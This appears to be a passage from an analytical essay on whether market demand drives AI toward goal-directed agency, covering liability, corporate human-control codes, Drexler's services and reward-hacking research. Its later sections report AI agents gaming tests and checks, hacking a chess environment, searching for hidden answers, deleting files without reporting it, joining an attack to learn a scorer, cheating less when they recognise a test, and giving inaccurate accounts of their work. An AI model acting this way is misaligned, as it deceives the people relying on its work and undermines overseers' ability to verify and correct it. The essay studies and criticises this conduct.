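This depends on the AIs having fairly stable goals, which the fourth link of the commercial argument is supposed to establish. If a refund agent just follows narrow rules, the risk of its A-corp losing money won't make it behave better, so the law would have to work through its owner or developer. Owners could also use an A-corp to limit what they pay. If an A-corp holds $50,000 and does $1 million of damage, its victims can recover only 5 percent from it. Under the proposal, owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented,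 but it might again be difficult to prove in court what a person should have known.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Microsoft wants limits that go beyond what the law requires. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027, so it isn't yet evidence of how Microsoft's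 models behave.

Under the rule about failing, Microsoft gives up some of what buyers pay for. If an agent can't recover a debt within its permissions, a lender who cares only about the money would want it to get around them. Microsoft may still gain, since many lenders would rather lose one payment than face a lawsuit over how an agent got it. These provisions don't require a person to approve each action, so a model could follow them and still be an Agent AI.

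Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that a company using AI should treat a model like a powerful employee, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control without being malicious. The company should limit what the model can reach, keep records that it can't alter, and have something other than the model check its work. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven such rules, including that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task.

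Nadella also wants the controls to sit outside the model, so that it can't bypass them. Knight's trading limits needed to work in much the same way. But a person may react too slowly to prevent large losses. At $10 million a minute, Knight would still have lost about $50 million if someone had taken five minutes to notice the fault and stop the router, so fast systems also need limits that act automatically.

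Nadella thinks human approval isn't enough if people treat AI as a black box and "simply accept or reject" its recommendations and actions, because they may not understand what they are approving. He also writes that a company can't outsource responsibility for what AI does on its behalf, whatever the model's developer has promised. That position suits Microsoft, which sells businesses AI models and the security software to manage them and would prefer that its customers accept the responsibility. It also broadly matches what happened to Air Canada and Knight.

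### Whether the limits will last

These limits may reflect a lasting preference for human decisions, or they may end once AI has proved reliable. Trading and medicine mostly support the second reading. Regulators long ago accepted trading without a person approving each order, and Utah's agreements set out steps toward letting AI prescribe without human approval. Utah's AI office says pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule." It excludes controlled drugs and emergency care for now, but it has not permanently ruled out any use.

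Utah's critics also mostly ask for better evidence. The medical board wanted to suspend the Doctronic program pending further discussion, and offered to help look for safe ways to use AI. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). But he and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing if it meets standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The stricter terms for Doctronic made the delay longer but didn't change its purpose.

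The legal rules give more support to the first reading. When a lawyer signs a filing, the judge has someone to question, fine or report to the bar, which even an AI that never invented a case would not provide. Clients may also want to decide for themselves whether to settle, however good the AI's judgment becomes. But lawyers and judges write most of these rules, and lawyers would lose work if anyone could sell legal advice from a machine, so the rules could last for decades without showing what clients prefer.

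Nadella gives two reasons for Microsoft's limits. The first is that we can't yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, though researchers may one day be able to. The second is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. This second reason will still apply to very reliable AI, just as companies limit what even their most trusted employees can do alone.

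The need for a person to approve each action has loosened in trading and under Utah's plan, but a person or company still has to answer for the result, and someone can still stop the system. A seller can meet these conditions with an Agent AI, especially one with narrow permissions, such as a short list of creams or a cap on total exposure. The law therefore shapes the third link of the commercial argument more than it breaks it, except where it reserves the work itself for a licensed person, as in much of legal practice.

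Nolla's pilot could also give some evidence of what patients prefer, because they can ask for a physician at any time without paying more. If many still do so after the AI has passed its tests, they probably value having a person decide. If hardly any do, that would suggest they care mainly about getting the right cream. But people who download an app for AI prescriptions are unlikely to object much to an AI prescribing, so offering the same choice to patients at an ordinary clinic would be a better test.

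## Whether a system that delivers outcomes must have goals of its own

Even if Nolla's app comes to prescribe acne creams without a doctor's approval, it could do the whole job by matching each scan and questionnaire with a suitable cream from a short list. It wouldn't need to pursue clear skin by other means, such as hiding a side effect from a doctor so that the patient keeps using the cream. The last step of the commercial argument is the stronger prediction that systems that act come to have world-directed objectives, which only a certain state of the world can satisfy.

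### Results without a search for new routes

Grace thinks the word "goal-directed" covers machines that have little in common. Her spectrum runs from a thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. The last system comes close to maximising utility, which means always choosing whatever scores highest on a single measure of value. The calculations are too hard for any real machine to do that perfectly, so Grace calls every real machine that pushes toward a goal a "pseudo-agent." A weak pseudo-agent makes a result much more likely, but it doesn't search for new ways to achieve it or change itself to pursue it more consistently.

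Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules. If it is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough of these rules, the robot could tidy the house reliably. If the owner locked the kitchen, a maximiser would look for the key or try the window, and might later hide the key to keep the owner from locking the door again. The robot would follow its rules for locked doors, and if it had none, it would probably stop. The Chinese lender's calling software, which ends the call when it can't classify a reply, is a weak pseudo-agent in commercial use.

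Large language models are harder to classify, because nobody can read their billions of parameters and list the rules. Grace guessed in 2022 that training produced something more like the robot than a maximiser, but said she didn't know. Carlsmith adds that all complex thinking, including planning a trip, ultimately consists of simple if-then steps. So a system made of rules may still plan, and the way to find out is to test it in a situation its designers didn't prepare it for.

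Grace also argues that buyers gain from goal-directedness because it saves them the work of deciding what an objective requires. But if a system's objective differs slightly from the buyer's, a more intensive search will produce more results that the buyer doesn't want. She therefore expects the market to favour a level of agency that achieves much of what users want without side effects that outweigh the benefits.

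A simple model shows what this level depends on. Suppose that agency of strength g is worth bg to the buyer and does kg²/2 of harm, of which the buyer bears a share s. The buyer's net gain is

bg − skg²/2

which is largest when g = b/(sk). If the buyer bears half the harm and strangers bear the rest, the buyer will choose twice as much agency as would be best for everyone. Grace also expects more agency than is socially optimal, for the same reason. The model implies, too, that safety research raises the demand for agency, because better-aligned systems have a lower k. All this assumes that harm grows faster than benefit and that buyers notice it in time.

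Grace offers only the minor evidence that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules over staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Sellers of AI now advertise something similar. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI presumably expects customers to value this restraint, as Grace would predict. But a model can respect more limits and still take on longer tasks, so the figures don't show that demand for agency has stopped growing.

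### Results that nobody can yet achieve

Jenner and Treutlein accept that a car can drive from one place to another without dangerous agency, but their argument is about objectives that humanity as a whole can't currently achieve. A system that reliably achieved one of these would almost by definition have to use new and strange methods. They think most such methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people, however the system works internally.

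Competition can also turn an easy objective into a hard one. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election for one party without doing anything alarming. Once the other party has such an AI too, each needs a better one to beat the other.

The reply is strong for elections, markets and wars, where the obstacles are other people, who can be deceived or overpowered. It is weaker where the difficulty is intellectual. A program might prove a theorem in a very strange way, but the steps of a proof are statements, and none of them acquires resources. Curing a disease falls somewhere in between. A system could find an unexpected molecule by searching through chemical structures, but the cure also requires trials, factories and permission. People already know how to arrange these, so the system that finds the molecule doesn't have to be the one that does the rest.

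### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines an economy that divides the work in this way, and calls it comprehensive AI services. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Developing a new service is itself a set of tasks that AI can increasingly do, from defining the service's function to testing it and correcting it after release. Together, these systems could then do anything a general agent could, even if each had a limited task. Drexler concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value."

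Drexler's services include agents that act in the world, as long as their capabilities are stable and bounded. He can therefore accept that buyers want outcomes and that acting is often more useful than advising, and still reject the argument's last step, that a system that delivers outcomes must have goals of its own. He also thinks services are easier to make safe, because a developer can test a component that won't change afterward, compare proposals from several independent systems, and use other systems to look for flaws.

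Part of the conclusion is true by definition. Drexler notes that "comprehensive" means the same for services as "general" does for agents, so anyone who thinks an agent could do more must doubt that comprehensive services are possible. But buyers also care about cost and convenience, and somebody has to choose the services and fit them together. Drexler answers that coordination can be a service too. In 2019 he also argued that a general agent would be needlessly complicated to build, but by 2023 he thought that large language models had considerably weakened this argument, because one model can supply many different abilities.

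One of his readers then described a customer whom the theory leaves out, someone who just wants more money in the bank. This customer would gain enormously from an agent that could earn money in an open-ended way with little or no supervision. The reader granted that services could do all the productive work in the economy. But with services alone, the customer would still have to decide whether to publish games, trade shares or sell insurance, and to choose again if the first business failed.

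A coordinating service could also make those decisions. But if it is allowed to enter any business and is judged only on profit, it is the agent the owner asked for. Drexler partly concedes this. He writes that people may build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", and that these present particularly difficult problems. He also expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to build them.

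An agent that makes money unsupervised may earn its owner less than expected, because if anyone can buy one, thousands of people will do so and compete for the same profits. The owner may also have to pay for any fraud the agent commits. This liability will deter a large company more than a person with few assets, who can't lose much in a lawsuit.

### A company in which no single part plans

Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive made of separate systems that predict earnings, write plans, predict what human judges would approve and hand out tasks. The example shows how a group of services can have an objective. He defines a planner as a system that uses a model of the world to choose plans that serve an objective, and then carries them out. The earnings predictor contains a model of the world but makes no plans. The plan writer doesn't execute its plans, and the system that hands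 out tasks helps to execute plans but doesn't choose them. Once connected, the systems meet the whole definition. Carlsmith points out that the designers would have connected them for that purpose.

Such a company could also evade its own safeguards. Suppose the second system writes 1,000 plans, 100 of them illegal, and the system that stands in for the judges recognises 98 of the illegal ones, so two get through. If breaking the law pays better than obeying it, those two will have the highest predicted earnings, and the company will carry out one of them. Although the stand-in misses few illegal plans, choosing the most profitable plan it approves amounts to searching for the ones it missed. Plans that make the company hard to switch off could get through in the same way, if they raise predicted earnings.

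Dividing the work still helps, because people can read a plan before one system passes it to the next, or test the stand-in separately on thousands of illegal plans. Drexler relies on these kinds of checks, and they work best when the systems are independent.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents had heard that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent of them cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated successfully, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected."

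The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A developer who tested each agent alone would have missed most of this. The results also suggest that limiting what agents see of each other's work could reduce cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

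### Three trading programs and a forklift

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, took up Gwern's claim that investors want "a money pump." He agrees that people are too slow to approve high-frequency trades. One could therefore tell an AI to maximise returns over a long period, but McCluskey describes three safer designs that he expects would usually bring the same benefits:

- The developers finish all the learning and choose the strategy before trading starts, while people still have time to take part.
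- The AI reacts only to patterns in numbers, and nothing in its training connects those numbers to the real world.
- The AI's objective covers only the next number that it is about to produce.

Other software could turn the numbers into trading orders. The result would be an Agent AI that trades without approval, although its objective includes nothing about companies, people or money.

The designs differ in how well they keep the market out of the objective. A strategy that people fix in advance can still manipulate prices if they selected it for profit in a simulation where prices respond to orders. The second program could learn to do the same without a concept of price, because its orders affect the numbers it sees next. If the developers reward it for a whole day's profit, learning that the numbers rise after a burst of buying increases its reward. The third design removes this incentive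 if the developers score each number only against the evidence available at the time. But a program that considers one number at a time can't plan how to spread out a fund's sale of a million shares to avoid driving down the price, so people would have to set the schedule.

McCluskey wouldn't want an AI of roughly human ability to choose the money pump. It might pick one that earns steadily and then collapses, as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did in 1998 and Bernard Madoff's fraud did in 2008. He says he would probably have chosen a dangerous one himself when he had less experience. This is a problem for Grace's claim, because buyers can only avoid side effects they expect.

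McCluskey also explains why owners might gradually hand over broader objectives. He imagines starting a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, he can give the cooks exact recipes and decide every policy himself. With thousands, he has to let employees decide how to balance taste against health. If he wants a business empire, he gives up managing and invests in many companies, rewarding those that maximise future profits without looking closely at how they do it. Owners of AI may also delegate more as their attention becomes the scarce resource, though AI could help them supervise more too. He guesses that human-level services will arrive between a few months and a decade before human-level AI with broad goals.

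The computer scientist Boaz Barak, also answering Gwern, argued that most of the intelligence will be in large, static models without goals, because it is hard to improve on training a model to predict a fixed body of data as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. His example is GPT-3.5. He says 99.9 percent of the computation went into an "intelligence forklift," a model that predicts the next piece of text, and a light "adapter" then made it a useful chatbot. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't insist on keeping a person in the loop.

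Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so that figure no longer describes the leading models. Even if it did, we could infer little about their goals from it, because a small amount of reinforcement learning can still determine what a model pursues. If the adapter really needs so little training, developers can easily give a very intelligent model a narrow objective. But anyone else who has the model can just as easily give it a broad one, much as Tallinn's main loop would turn a tool into an agent.

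### When a model can't pass the test honestly

Training might produce strong agency even if buyers don't want it. In programming, developers train models by rewarding them for code that passes tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that the reward typically depends only on the final state of the code, after the developers apply the model's changes and run the tests. Suppose a function should sort any list, and the only test gives it the list 3, 1, 2. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 earns the same reward as one that sorts.

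Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a gap. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the task's set-up. The models showed that they knew their behaviour went against users' intentions, and they disavowed cheating when METR asked about it.

Models seem to cheat most when they can't succeed honestly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard problems and files containing most of the tests. Nine problems were ambiguous, in that the tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. For some of these, an agent could hardly pass without writing the expected answers into its program or changing the tests.

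| Agent | Wrote in answers, 145 clear problems | Wrote in answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

The three agents together did this in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous problems, but in only 4 of 435 attempts at clear ones. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to rank the agents.

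*ImpossibleBench* (2025) made the tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time in one version. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but it hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs. In one case it edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs.

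Newer models can be very persistent. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models in an environment that contained no answers, and nearly every model looked for them anyway. The models searched the project's history for the real fix, inspected the stored data behind that history, and searched the file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

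This escalation looks like a search for new routes, which a weak pseudo-agent does not do. But Gui thinks the models learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. A model that often found the fix in a project's history may have learned to look there whenever it gets stuck, just as Grace's robot moves north whenever it is in the hallway. Both explanations fit the behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers could block every familiar way of cheating and leave open one that training has never rewarded, which a model with only a learned habit should miss.

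### Goals that no buyer asked for

On either explanation, the models weren't pursuing what a buyer would want. A company that pays for a sorting function wants sorted lists, but the cheat gives it a program that will fail on almost every real list. If these models have a goal, it is to pass the check. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* describes the objective in a user's prompt as a proxy, because the model is running a policy that training selected for scoring well with graders. Demand contributes by giving developers a reason to train models for success on hard tasks. But the cheating comes from the difficulty of measuring success, which is also why a support agent can earn a fee when a frustrated customer stops replying.

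The goal of passing a check usually concerns only a few files and ends with the task, but it can lead an agent to act far outside the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents working on a benchmark joined an attack on an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

Cawley (2026) warns in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that small cheats predict worse behaviour where more is at stake. An experiment in *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* gives this some support. After a model was trained on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the effect of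 ordinary training could be smaller.

Having a goal is also different from pursuing it regardless of the harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone who claims AI systems would disempower humanity has to show that the systems would accept that much harm to achieve their goals. He doubts that they would, and reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused on moral grounds. That answer is weak evidence, since METR's models also disavowed cheating when asked. But editing a chess file doesn't show a willingness to do serious harm either.

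Buyers have good reason to avoid models that cheat, and some sellers now offer models that rarely do. The safety firm Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of all, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

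All of these models can act, so the ability to act doesn't determine how far a system will go to succeed. The low rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models on the market, is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the claim in If Anyone Builds It that AI becomes more driven as developers make it more effective.

However, low cheating rates may partly reflect the tests. Gabor and colleagues found that newer reasoning models from Anthropic cheated less on their fixed set of problems, but they couldn't rule out that the models were cheating on harder problems instead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.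 For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same statement lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but if they hold up, a model that can recognise a test without being told might cheat five times as often at work as in the laboratory.

Commercial pressure can only reduce the cheating that somebody notices. If a developer penalises a model whenever a reviewer catches it cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by hiding it better. At first, peralice thought the graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating in several runs, because its account of its work sounded honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in that account differed slightly from those in its code. A customer who read only the account would have thought the job was done properly.
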